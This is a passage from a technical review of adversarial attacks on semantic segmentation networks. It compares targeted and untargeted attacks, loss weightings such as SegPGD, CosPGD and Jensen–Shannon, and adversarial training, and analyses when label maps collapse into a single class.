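| Minimum variance | Agreement between dropout passes | Epistemic uncertainty fell overall, but less along edges |
| Uniform target, background | Background at every pixel | Both kinds fell at every pixel |
| Uniform target, "full break" | A wrong label | No similar reduction, although a large region changed label |

The evidence is two photographs with their label maps and uncertainty maps. Ledda and colleagues give no table of averages or success rates for segmentation, and they call the result a preliminary example.

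Some of the fall in uncertainty follows from the objective. The loss is smallest when the target class has a probability of 1 at every pixel, which makes the entropy 0. If the attack raises the probability of background to 0.95 at some pixel, the entropy there over VOC's 21 classes can't exceed 0.35 nats, where the maximum is 3.04. The confidence of the result therefore can't show whether the model has reverted to the class prior, because the attack is designed to push confidence beyond the 0.74 that reversion predicts.

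Comparing the background target with the wrong-label target is more informative because both attacks use a similar strategy, but the targets differ in more than class frequency. In a photograph that is 80 percent background and 20 percent bird, the background target requires new labels for 20 percent of the pixels. The wrong-label target, which contains no correct labels, requires new labels for all of them, and the perturbation budget may have been too small for that.

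Ledda and colleagues' experiments with whole-image classifiers make this more plausible. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they compared an attack towards the most likely wrong class with one towards the class the network already preferred. The first attack raised the uncertainty until the label changed and then lowered it, while the second lowered it from the start. The difference narrowed with larger budgets, though in some cases it persisted at 8/255. A wrong-label attack on a segmentation network at 2/255 could still be raising the uncertainty at many pixels, so a larger budget might have produced a wrong map with high confidence.

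*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) also sets all-background and all-foreground maps as targets, but it changes the network's weights instead of the image. It estimates uncertainty by searching for a network that still fits the training data but predicts something different on a new scan. If it finds one, the training data did not determine the prediction. The method provides no evidence on whether a perturbed image leads an unchanged network to collapse.

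### How easily VOC images turn into background

Rony and colleagues measured how large a perturbation has to be to make a network label whole VOC images as background. They chose this target because untargeted attacks can produce unrealistic maps that a filter would easily reject, whereas an all-background map contains no object of interest. An attack succeeded when the network gave the target label to at least 99 percent of the labelled pixels. The table gives the median perturbation, in units of 1/255, for two networks and two attacks, their own ALMA prox and PGD with cross-entropy. Failed attacks count as 255.

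| Attack | Network | Any wrong label | All background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | DeepLabV3+ | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| ALMA prox | HRNet | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| PGD | DeepLabV3+ | 80.10 | 0.37 |
| PGD | HRNet | 152.08 | 0.50 |

Rony and colleagues expected most attacks to need only small perturbations for the background target, because background is the most frequent class in VOC. But frequency alone cannot explain the results. For PGD, the untargeted perturbation is more than 200 times as large as the targeted one, while for ALMA prox, which does not use cross-entropy, it is only 1.3 to 1.6 times as large. Most of the gap for PGD must therefore come from the attack, probably because effort is wasted on pixels that are already misclassified when cross-entropy is used without a target. The rest of the gap may reflect how many pixels have to change. Background covers 74 percent of the validation pixels,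 so the targeted attack has to relabel only about a quarter of them, whereas the untargeted attack has to make nearly all of them wrong.

Background could also be an easy target for reasons unrelated to its frequency. *RePAIR* (2026), which concerns attackers who tamper with a network's training, describes VOC's background as a varied collection of visual content rather than a compact object class. A network may therefore accept many different patterns as background.

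For Cityscapes, which has no background class, Rony and colleagues built a target from the most common training label at each position and smoothed the result. This target is roughly the street layout a network would predict if it fell back on how often each class appears at each position. Reaching it took a larger perturbation than causing arbitrary errors with an untargeted attack. With ALMA prox, the median was 1.15/255 instead of 0.24/255 on DeepLabV3+, and 0.65/255 instead of 0.33/255 on SegFormer. The comparison is uneven because the target requires a specific label at each pixel, while the untargeted attack accepts any wrong one. Still, if the networks strongly tended to fall back on this layout, one would expect a smaller perturbation to be enough.

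### Targets other than the majority class

The target class does not have to be frequent. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) used two methods to attack two networks on 500 Cityscapes images. One of their several targets was a single random class for the whole image. In their tests of whether attacks carry over to other networks, the network the attack was made for gave the intended label to at least 96 percent of the pixels in each attacked image. They do not break the results down by class, so it is unclear whether road was an easier target than, say, bicycle.

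The perturbation budget was probably large. In the experiments where the attacker also tried to evade a detector, the root-mean-square change could reach 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 15/255. Even so, success with a random class suggests that attacks do more than remove evidence. If a perturbation only erased the pattern in the image, the network would predict its default class and the attacker would have no way to pick another.

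Xiao and colleagues cut overlapping patches from each image, ran the network on every patch separately and compared the labels where two patches overlapped. The labels mostly agreed on clean images but differed widely on attacked ones. With five or more overlaps, this test separated attacked from clean Cityscapes images almost perfectly. The attacks also rarely worked on another network, even one with the same architecture trained from different random starting weights. The perturbation's effect therefore seems to depend closely on the particular network and on the view of the image it receives.

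Croce and colleagues illustrate a more recent attack with a much smaller budget, ε = 2/255. They took a single validation image from ADE20K and aimed every pixel at grass, then at sky in a second attack. The attacks completely changed the label map of a standard network but barely changed that of a network trained on perturbed images (adversarial training). Croce and colleagues report no success rate for these targets. Grass and sky also tend to fill large areas, so the example does not show how well the attack would work for a small object such as a lamp.

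The attack ran for 300 iterations and started with a larger budget than it finally allowed: 4/255 for the first 90 iterations, 3/255 for the next 90 and 2/255 for the last 120. It lowered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from certainty about the target. From Croce and colleagues' derivative, the push on the target's score at a pixel has the size

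$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(c)\,\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)\,\ln\frac{1+p(c)}{p(c)}$$

| Probability of the target class | Push with Jensen–Shannon | Push with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.100 |

Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the pixels that give the target class the lowest probability. The Jensen–Shannon loss instead pushes hardest on pixels that already give the target, grass, a probability of about one third, and very little on pixels that practically rule it out. Its formula therefore predicts that grass should spread first to pixels where it was already plausible, though this is not an experimental finding.

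### The effect of adversarial training

The robust network in the grass and sky example came from a method that Croce and colleagues call PIR-AT. Segmentation networks usually start from a network trained to classify whole images. PIR-AT starts from a classifier that already resists attacks, then trains it on segmentation images perturbed within 4/255 by five steps of PGD. On VOC, 50 passes through the training data with PIR-AT gave about the same robustness as 300 passes from an ordinary starting point.

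In 2023, Croce and colleagues tested these networks with untargeted attacks. Their evaluation, SEA, runs three attacks with different losses and keeps the worst result. The table shows the percentage of pixels that remain correct, which is 100 minus the APSR.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 93.4 | 4.9 | – | – | – |
| VOC, DDC-AT (an earlier defence) | 92.8 | – | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
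| VOC, PIR-AT | 92.7 | – | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| ADE20K, two-step adversarial training | 73.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADE20K, PIR-AT | 70.5 | – | 55.5 | 26.4 | 3.1 |

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. The DDC-AT network failed almost completely at 4/255, and Rony and colleagues had already made a network with the same defence label VOC images as background, using a median perturbation of 0.52/255. The two-step version on ADE20K also failed, although it was more accurate than PIR-AT on clean images.

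The untargeted results put a rough limit on how often the PIR-AT network can collapse. If an attack made the network label a scene without grass entirely as grass, no pixel would be correct. At 4/255, average accuracy on ADE20K was still 55.5 percent. If the unaffected images kept the clean average of 70.5 percent, at most about 21 percent of the images could have lost all their correct labels. Unless attacks stronger than SEA exist, collapse into an absent class must be uncommon at 4/255, and rarer still at 2/255, the budget used in the illustration. At 12/255 only 3.1 percent of the pixels remain correct, so this argument no longer rules out widespread collapse. The training raises the perturbation budget that a collapse requires. Croce and colleagues do not report whether the grass target succeeds at the higher budgets.

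*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) includes the PIR-AT results in a review of robust training and concludes that such training helps somewhat but still leaves a significant gap to true reliability. *FSPGD* (2025) reports that training on images perturbed by its attack gives competitive or better mIoU under strong attacks. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026) reports further gains from training on images perturbed by an attack that first changes low-confidence pixels and then spreads to more confident ones.

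### The least likely class as the target

Another common targeted attack aims at the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) compared it with the untargeted attack on VOC, using a DeepLabv3+ network with an APSR of 2.92 percent on clean images. Both versions of I-FGSM ran for 5, 10 and 20 iterations at the three budgets.

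| Budget ε | Untargeted APSR | Least-likely-class APSR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.73% | 64.30% |
| 8 | 74.94% | 82.51% |
| 16 | 80.98% | 91.68% |

The targeted attack misclassified 8 to 11 percentage points more of the pixels than the untargeted one, but it did not aim the whole image at one class. In Maag and Fischer's formula, the target label has a pixel index, so a road pixel might have train as its target while a neighbouring building pixel has bicycle. Their description of the results fits this reading. The iterative targeted attack produced maps with comparatively many segments and classes, whereas the untargeted one left fewer classes, so the attack with the higher APSR was further from collapse. The difference in APSR is therefore not evidence that an attacker can push an image into an improbable class more easily than into a probable one.

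The APSR also counts any wrong label as a success, so these figures do not measure how many pixels reached their least likely class. A road pixel pushed towards train, for example, counts as soon as it is labelled pavement. The advantage probably comes from the loss, because a target with a probability near 0 gives even the most confident pixels a strong gradient from the first step. With a single FGSM step the advantage was much smaller, at 1 to 2 percentage points, which suggests that it builds up over the iterations.

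### From a chosen collapse to an unprompted one

The single-class attacks show that a perturbation of 2/255 or less can push a standard network most or all of the way to a uniform map. In Ledda and colleagues' two photographs, the choice of class also seems to affect how certain the network becomes. Neither result implies that pixels drift towards the same class when the attacker doesn't choose one, because the targeted loss pushes every pixel towards $c$ at every step.

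An untargeted attack also has to change the pixels that truly are background, which is a reason to expect that it won't turn the whole image into background.

A more useful experiment would be to target each of VOC's 21 classes in turn on the same image and record the smallest perturbation budget that produces a uniform map. Researchers could then run an untargeted attack on that image and check whether the dominant class in the output is one of those that needed a small budget. To separate the effect of class frequency from that of the number of pixels to change, they would need images in which a rare class fills most of the frame.

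## Untargeted attacks that end in one class

Maag and Fischer (2023) reported the clearest case of collapse without a chosen target. In their tests on Cityscapes, PGD often produced a uniform wrong map and otherwise changed few pixels. They do not count the collapsed images or show any of the maps, so readers can only infer what happened from the set-up and the scores.

Maag and Fischer used trained networks from a public library. They report running times for PGD on Cityscapes for two of them, DeepLabv3+ and the faster BiSeNet, which have clean mIoUs of 79.61 and 74.37 percent. They halved the height and width of the images to save memory and ran PGD for 40 steps of size 1/30, with ε = 1 and one restart. They attacked two VOC networks in the same way but mention uniform maps only for Cityscapes.

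Their remedy drops from the loss every pixel that the network already gets wrong with a probability of at least 75 percent:

$$L^0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_z m_z L_z, \qquad m_z = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if pixel } z \text{ is wrong with probability} \ge 0.75 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss keeps the less certain errors because the perturbation continues to change pixels after the loss drops them, and a barely misclassified pixel could then return to its correct label. With this loss, the APSR of PGD rose by up to 62.5 percentage points, and the network mislabelled almost all images.

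That gain limits what "often" can mean. An APSR can't exceed 100 percent, so plain PGD must have scored 37.5 percent or less on the network with the largest gain, presumably one of the two trained on Cityscapes. If every pixel was wrong in the collapsed images and 5 percent were wrong in the others, at most 34 percent of the images had collapsed. The limit is higher if part of each image really belonged to the dominant class, because a collapsed image then adds less to the average.

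The improved attack may have collapsed nearly every image to one class, or it may have replaced the uniform maps with maps of several wrong classes. Maag and Fischer report the APSR and the fall in mIoU, but both would be much the same in either case.

### A later study with a different result

In 2024, Maag and colleagues ran PGD on five Cityscapes networks and found it about as strong as I-FGSM on most of them, which they attributed to the similarity of the two attacks. They don't mention uniform maps under PGD.

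The networks may explain some of the difference. Both studies attacked a DeepLabv3+ at the same reduced resolution, but its clean mIoU was 79.61 percent in the first and 80.21 percent in the second, so the weights or the evaluation must have differed. The later study also included two transformers, SETR and SegFormer, which often resisted attacks better than the convolutional networks did.

The loss is a stronger candidate. The 2024 study used the PGD code of Rony and colleagues with its default settings, and Rony and colleagues had tested PGD with two losses. One was cross-entropy. The other, the difference of logits ratio, compares scores directly:

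$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_y - \max_{k \ne y} s_k}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A pixel with scores of 2, 1 and 0 has a ratio of 0.5 if the first class is correct, and the ratio stays at 0.5 if all the scores are ten times larger. Under cross-entropy, the larger scores would leave the pixel with almost no gradient. On a DeepLabV3+ model for Cityscapes, PGD with this ratio needed a median perturbation of 17.75/255 to make 99 percent of the pixels wrong. With cross-entropy, both PGD and I-FGSM failed to do so on at least half of the images, even with no limit on how much they could change the colour values.

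The running times in the 2023 study suggest another explanation for why the images fell into two groups. I-FGSM with 20 steps took 3.01 seconds per image on DeepLabv3+, so 40 steps should take about 6 seconds, but PGD took 60.15. The other three networks show a similar gap of roughly nine to ten times. Rony and colleagues' version of PGD would take about that long, because it repeats the 40-step attack 13 times in a binary search for the smallest budget at which 99 percent of the pixels are wrong. Maag and Fischer don't mention such a search, so this is a conjecture. If the search found no successful budget for an image and returned the original, only the network's ordinary errors would remain.

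On this reading, ε = 1 was the upper end of the search, and the perturbations behind the uniform maps may have been large. The 99 percent rule would also require the dominant class to be nearly absent from the true scene. The sharp split between images would then come from the search and would not be evidence that networks switch suddenly from a normal map to a uniform one. The conjecture does not explain why PGD did better in 2024. If both studies ran the same search, the difference must come from the loss, the networks or some other setting.

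### Where the cross-entropy gradient goes

From the first step of an attack, the cross-entropy gradient can be heavily biased towards pixels that are already wrong. For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels with two plausible classes at each pixel, a network might give the correct class a probability of 0.99 at 950 pixels and 0.01 at the other 50. The gradient with respect to the class scores then has length 0.014 at each correct pixel and 1.40 at each wrong one. These lengths add up to 13 for the correct pixels and 70 for the wrong ones, so 5 percent of the pixels supply 84 percent of the total before the attack has changed any predictions. When the two groups' gradients favour conflicting changes to the image, the wrong pixels usually determine the result.

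In 2022, Gu and colleagues split the loss during an attack into the parts from correctly classified and misclassified pixels, and found that the misclassified pixels contributed most of the loss.

PGD can still work despite this flaw. With ε = 8/255, Gu and colleagues' plain PGD reduced the mIoU of a standard PSPNet on Cityscapes from 73.98 percent to 0.96 percent in 10 steps and 0.27 percent in 100. This is compatible with the failures in Rony and colleagues' tests, because an attack can reduce mIoU to almost zero and still miss the 99 percent APSR threshold. For example, if road covers 40 percent of the pixels and an attack leaves 2 percent of all pixels correct, every one of them road, the IoU of road is at most 5 percent and the mean over 19 classes is at most 0.26 percent. If this happened on every image, the APSR would be 98 percent each time and every attack would count as a failure.

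Cross-entropy alone is therefore a poor explanation for the low APSR that Maag and Fischer found. A budget of 1/255, if they used one, or a search with a strict threshold would explain it better.

### Changing the weight of each pixel

Gu and colleagues' own remedy, SegPGD, weights the two groups of pixels differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_z + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_z, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

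where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, so only correct pixels count. At step 6 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and at step 10 they are 0.55 and 0.45. Gu and colleagues let the wrong pixels back in because a constant λ of 0 worked badly: after a few steps, pixels that the attack had stopped defending became correct again. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also did worse than the rising schedule.

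Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the division into two groups with a continuous weight. They multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the correct label, which is

$$w_z = \frac{p_z(y_z)}{\lVert p_z \rVert}$$

The weight is almost 1 at pixels the model classifies correctly with high confidence and almost 0 at pixels it misclassifies with high confidence. It needs no schedule, and it changes smoothly when a pixel's predicted label changes, whereas the weight in SegPGD jumps.

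Croce and colleagues change the loss to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which they use to drive predictions away from the correct label. In their grass and sky attacks, they used it to pull predictions towards a target. Each pixel can contribute at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the loss, and the gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches zero.

The table compares how strongly each loss pushes on the correct class's score at four pixels, again with two plausible classes. Only comparisons within a row matter, because PGD uses the sign of the image gradient, not its overall size. The CosPGD weight is treated as fixed within each step.

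| Loss | Correct, p = 0.99 | Correct, p = 0.6 | Wrong, p = 0.4 | Wrong, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 75 percent cut-off | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway (λ = 0.25) | 0.008 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.023 |

Under cross-entropy, the confidently wrong pixel has 99 times the influence of the confidently correct one. Halfway through the attack, SegPGD reduces this ratio only to 33, and by its last steps it is close to ordinary PGD. The ratio is about 7 with the Jensen–Shannon loss and 1 with CosPGD. The 75 percent cut-off, CosPGD and the Jensen–Shannon loss all give the most weight to pixels near a decision boundary.

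Agnihotri and colleagues call their objective fully differentiable, so the gradient may also pass through the weight. With two classes, the weighted loss is highest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.4, and it falls towards zero as that probability drops. If the gradient does pass through the weight, the attack would stop pushing a pixel soon after its prediction flips, and it would pull very confident errors back towards the decision boundary. A map that collapsed into one class under this attack should therefore have uncertain predictions.

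Readers also have to check which version of CosPGD a comparison used. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*, Croce's supplement to the paper that introduced the Jensen–Shannon attack, defines the weight with a sigmoid of each score, while Agnihotri and colleagues use a softmax over all the scores. In Croce and colleagues' tests on a standard VOC network at 1/255, SegPGD was the stronger attack, leaving 12.9 percent of the pixels correct, compared with 17.2 percent for CosPGD. *FSPGD*, from February 2025, reports that CosPGD was stronger on a Cityscapes PSPNet at 8/255, with an mIoU of 0.09 percent, compared with 1.13 percent under SegPGD. The different weights may explain part of the reversal, but the networks, datasets and budgets also differ.

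Whether an attack should ignore pixels that are already wrong seems to depend on the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues also tried a masked cross-entropy that ignores all wrong pixels, even the uncertain ones. On their robust VOC network, the Jensen–Shannon attack was slightly stronger at 4/255, leaving 88.7 percent of pixels correct against 89.2 percent for the masked loss. At 12/255 the masked loss was clearly stronger, leaving 31.5 percent correct against 38.6 percent. They conjecture that a large budget moves wrong pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely become correct again, even when the loss ignores them.

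These weightings should also affect how easily a collapse forms. Pixels that have already changed to a shared runner-up class pull others towards it, and a loss that ignores confident errors removes this feedback. Uniform maps should therefore be rarer with the 75 percent cut-off than with plain cross-entropy, but nobody seems to have counted them for either loss.

The published scores don't show what share of pixels is assigned to each predicted class. Gu and colleagues plot the share of misclassified pixels at each step and give mIoU in their tables, while Croce and colleagues report accuracy and mIoU. Agnihotri and colleagues aim to balance errors across locations in the image, so a map that is wrong everywhere meets their aim equally well whether it contains one class or ten.

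### Which class gains the attacker most

Suppose an image contains four classes with true shares of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent. If an attack turns the whole predicted map into one class with true share $q$, the pixels of that class remain correct, so the APSR is $1-q$. That class has an IoU of $q$, since it now covers the whole image, and the other three each have an IoU of 0, so the mIoU is $q/4$.

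| All pixels become | APSR | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| The 60% class | 40% | 15% |
| The 25% class | 75% | 6.25% |
| The 10% class | 90% | 2.5% |
| The 5% class | 95% | 1.25% |
| A class not in the image | 100% | 0% |

An attacker who is rewarded for misclassified pixels gains least by collapsing the map to the most frequent class in the image. Cross-entropy loss ranks the outcomes the same way. If the collapsed map gives its class a probability of 0.97 and the other three classes 0.01 each, the average loss is 1.86 when that class covers 60 percent of the pixels and 4.38 when it covers 5 percent.

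Weighting the classes equally does not reverse the order. Croce and colleagues also attack mIoU by lowering an upper bound on it, the accuracy averaged over classes. This average is 25 percent after a collapse into any of the four classes, because one class is entirely correct and three are entirely wrong. The true mIoU, however, ranges from 1.25 to 15 percent, depending on the class.

A collapse into a large class would also be unstable under losses that ignore pixels that are already misclassified. Once the model predicts road everywhere, for example, the true road pixels are the only correct ones left, so nearly all of the gradient pushes toward changing them. The all-road prediction would last only if the attack ran out of steps or perturbation budget.

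Reverting to the class prior, by predicting a class that is common in training, helps the attacker only when that class is rare in the attacked image. Background is the network's most frequent training class on VOC. If a bird covers 90 percent of a VOC photograph, turning everything into background gives an APSR of 90 percent. In an ordinary VOC image, background covers about three quarters of the frame, so the same collapse gives an APSR of only about 25 percent.

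Accuracy figures can therefore rule out some collapses even when nobody has published the segmentation maps. On the VOC network with the DDC-AT defence, Croce and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon attack at 8/255 left 0.0 percent of the pixels correct. All-background maps would have left about 74 percent correct, so almost none of the maps can have been all background. On the standard VOC network at 1/255, the same attack left 8.2 percent correct. If background covered its usual share of the collapsed images, at most 11 percent of the images can have collapsed entirely to background. Neither result rules out collapse into a class absent from the scene.

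### Near-zero mIoU without a uniform map

In the Cityscapes comparison in *FSPGD*, plain PGD reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet to 1.70 percent and CosPGD reduced it to 0.09 percent. Assume again that road covers 40 percent of each image. If the model predicted road for every pixel in a share $f$ of the images, the correctly labelled road in those images would make up $0.4f$ of all pixels, so the IoU of road would be at least $0.4f$. The mean covers 19 classes, so $f$ is at most $19 \times \text{mIoU} / 0.4$. This limit is 81 percent of the images for plain PGD and about 4 percent for CosPGD. The lower score is therefore strong evidence against collapse into road, although both scores are compatible with collapse into a rarer class.

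*FSPGD*'s own attack works on the features inside the network and does not use the predicted labels. One part of its loss makes the features of the attacked image unlike those of the clean image. The other part finds places with similar features in the clean image, such as the two wheels of a bicycle, and makes their features unlike each other. The attack reduced the mIoU of the same network to 0.93 percent. Because the loss separates similar regions, there is little reason to expect one label everywhere, though the final layers could still assign the same class to quite different features.

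*CrACK* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner counterexample. It attacks systems that combine several large vision models to segment an image into classes named in text. The attacker alters the code that passes information between the models, not the photograph, so this is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. In one stage, the attack swaps the class names one for one, giving each class a label whose text description is as distant as possible from its own. A low mIoU can therefore conceal that every region has kept its outline and only its name has changed.

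Two of the simple comparisons that Liu and colleagues ran on VOC have almost the same score and very different maps:

| Change to the system | mIoU | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | Normal segmentation |
| Random one-for-one exchange of class names | 4.14% | The same regions with other names |
| All-zero matrix where the models' features combine | 3.49% | One label everywhere |

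The last column is inferred from how the system works, not measured. Swapping class names leaves the share of the largest predicted class unchanged, so by that measure nothing has collapsed. The all-zero matrix gives every location the same combined feature, so the system has no basis for giving them different labels. The label was probably background, since an all-background map scores about 3.5 percent (74 percent divided by 21 classes). Even if it was, that would not be evidence of reversion to the class prior, because a feature of all zeros gives every class the same score and the winner then depends on how the software breaks ties.

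The full attack reduced the average mIoU of one such system, Trident, from 45.8 to 1.55 percent across eight benchmarks. An ordinary perturbation, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 against the features of one component, CLIP, lowered it only to 44.29 percent, perhaps because the other components still received usable information.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) changes a few pixels by a large amount instead of all pixels by a little. The attacker sees only the predicted labels and may query the network up to 1,000 times per image. SegPAR searches for influential pixels within the region of each class in the clean prediction and sets their colour values to 0 or 255. On 100 Cityscapes images, changing 3.53 percent of the pixels reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet from 79.3 to 5.7 percent. Changing 3.96 percent left SegFormer with an mIoU of 34.1 percent.

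The PSPNet score is just high enough to rule out that all 100 images collapsed into the same single class. If they had, only that class could have an IoU above zero, and the mean over 19 classes could not exceed 5.3 percent. Different images may still have collapsed into different classes, and some may not have collapsed at all.

Song and colleagues also track pixels as the attack proceeds. A misclassified pixel may keep its wrong label, return to the original one or move to another wrong class. Earlier attacks of this type rewarded every change of label, including returns. SegPAR adds a point for each newly changed pixel, subtracts one for each return and gives nothing for a move between wrong classes. The reward is no higher when the wrong labels agree, so any uniform map the attack produced would be a by-product.

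They also plot the IoU of each class against the number of queries, in a comparison on DeepLabV3 that used the older reward. The IoU for traffic signs, traffic lights, persons and riders dropped sharply within about 200 queries. These curves are more informative than a mean, but the IoU for persons falls by the same amount whether the misclassified person pixels are all labelled road or are spread over ten classes.

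Adversarially trained networks can appear to collapse when they have not. In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues found that networks trained by Croce and colleagues' method protect large objects more than small ones. An attack that removes only the small objects can lower the mIoU steeply without causing a collapse, much as with the small birds on VOC.

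## Experiments on which pixels change label first

Reversion to the class prior and a shared runner-up class both predict that uncertain pixels change label first, as the car pixel with weaker evidence did in the Bayes example. A direct test would record each pixel's confidence on the clean image and the attack step at which its label changed, but none of the studies below did this. Most of them focused an attack on uncertain pixels and measured whether more pixels ended up mislabeled, which is only indirect evidence of the order in which pixels change.

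### Distance to the decision boundary

In a linear model, the smallest change to the image that moves pixel $z$ from its predicted class $\hat y$ to another class $y'$ has the length

$$\delta_z = \frac{p_z(\hat y) - p_z(y')}{\lVert \nabla_x\,(p_z(\hat y) - p_z(y')) \rVert_2}$$

If $y'$ is the second most likely class, the numerator is the probability margin, and the denominator measures how fast that margin shrinks as the image changes. A pixel with a margin of 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.05 lies at a distance of 2, while one with a margin of 0.6 and a gradient of length 1.2 lies at 0.5. The second pixel has a larger margin but needs only a quarter of the perturbation. If the budget limits the change to each colour value, as in most of these attacks, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components replaces its length, and the order of the pixels may change again.

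The estimate also exaggerates the distance of confident pixels, because softmax flattens out near a probability of 1. Suppose a pixel has two plausible classes and the gap between their scores depends linearly on the image. At a probability of 0.99 the gap is 4.6, so the true distance to the boundary is 4.6 units, where one unit is the image change that moves the gap by 1. The estimate is 49.5 units, more than ten times too large. At a probability of 0.6 the estimate is 0.42, close to the true distance of 0.41.

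All the pixels share one perturbation, which Maag and Fischer point out need not follow the shortest path to the boundary for any particular pixel. Song and colleagues describe an attack on segmentation as crossing many boundaries that differ by pixel and class. A pixel close to its boundary can keep its label for a while if most other pixels pull the perturbation in another direction.

### Weighting the loss by uncertainty

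In 2023, Maag and Fischer multiplied each pixel's loss by $e^{U}$, where $U$ is a measure of uncertainty. They tried four measures on a DeepLabv3+ network for Cityscapes.

| Measure | Uncertainty $U$ | Range of weights with 19 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin | 1 minus the gap between the top two classes | 1 to 2.7 |
| Largest difference | 1 minus the gap between the most and least likely classes | 1 to 2.7 |
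| Mean margin | 1 minus the average gap between the top class and the others | 1 to 2.7 |
| Entropy | The entropy itself | 1 to 19 |

The four measures gave similar results, which were almost indistinguishable for FGSM, PGD and ALMA prox. The probability margin did worst overall, and entropy was slightly better for I-FGSM. Maag and Fischer conclude that it helps to consider more than one rival class. The range of the weights may also explain entropy's slight advantage, since entropy can raise a pixel's weight to 19, compared with at most 2.7 for the other measures.

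The largest difference and the mean margin performed almost identically, which follows from their definitions. With $C$ classes and a top probability of $\hat p$, the mean margin equals $(C\hat p - 1)/(C-1)$, so it depends only on $\hat p$. The largest difference is close to $\hat p$ whenever some class has a probability near 0. For $\hat p = 0.6$, the mean margin is 0.58 and the largest difference is about 0.60.

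With two plausible classes, plain cross-entropy already gives a correctly classified pixel with confidence 0.6 about 40 times the influence of one with confidence 0.99. This may be why the choice of measure mattered so little. If each step treats the weights as fixed, the margin weight raises this ratio to about 87 and the entropy weight raises it to about 74.

Neither weight solves the problem of pixels that are already wrong. Under entropy weighting, a pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.01 still influences the attack more than the uncertain correct pixel does, at 1.05 against 0.78. The loss that ignores confidently wrong pixels removes that influence, and it generally outperformed entropy weighting on both datasets and all the networks. Combining this cut-off with entropy weighting gave no improvement over the cut-off alone. Extra emphasis on uncertain pixels therefore seems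 to add little once the attack stops targeting pixels it has already changed.

### The certified radius-guided attack

Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, rank pixels with a tool from research on defences. A pixel's certified radius is a perturbation size below which its label provably cannot change. Qu and colleagues add random noise to several copies of the image, average the network's predictions and compute

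$$r_z = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\max_c G_z(c)\big)$$

where $G_z(c)$ is the averaged probability of class $c$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius is 0 at an averaged probability of 0.5 and $2.33\sigma$ at 0.99. It therefore ranks pixels purely by their confidence under noise. By default the attack uses eight noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.001$, about a quarter of one colour level, so the ranking is probably close to that of ordinary confidence.

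Each pixel's loss then has the weight $1/(1+e^{2r_z-4})$. Taken literally, with $\sigma = 0.001$, this formula gives every pixel a weight of about 0.98, and the attack would hardly differ from PGD. The software presumably measures the radius $r_z$ in units of $\sigma$, which makes the weight 0.97 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.34 at 0.99 and 0.03 at 0.9999.

The table shows the percentage of pixels still correct after each attack, with a limit of 1.5 on the length of the whole perturbation.

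| Dataset and network | PGD | Certified radius-guided PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet | 39.7 | 30.9 |
| Cityscapes, HRNet | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| ADE20K, PSANet | 18.2 | 14.6 |

Qu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13.9 percent over PGD across all their settings. They attribute it to the choice of vulnerable pixels, but the weights may have a second effect. The formula uses the network's confidence in its predicted class, even if that class is wrong, and the attack recomputes the radii as it runs. If it computes them on the perturbed image, a confidently misclassified pixel gets a large radius and a small weight. Part of the gain could then come from giving less weight to pixels that are already wrong, as with the cut-off.

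Qu and colleagues also examined where the perturbation falls. On ten VOC images, their attack put most of it on pixels with small radii, while PGD put most of it on pixels with large radii. This comparison does not show which pixels change label, because changing one pixel's colour can alter labels elsewhere. Their closest evidence on that question is a single photograph whose upper part had small radii. Most of the pixels there became misclassified under their attack but not under PGD.

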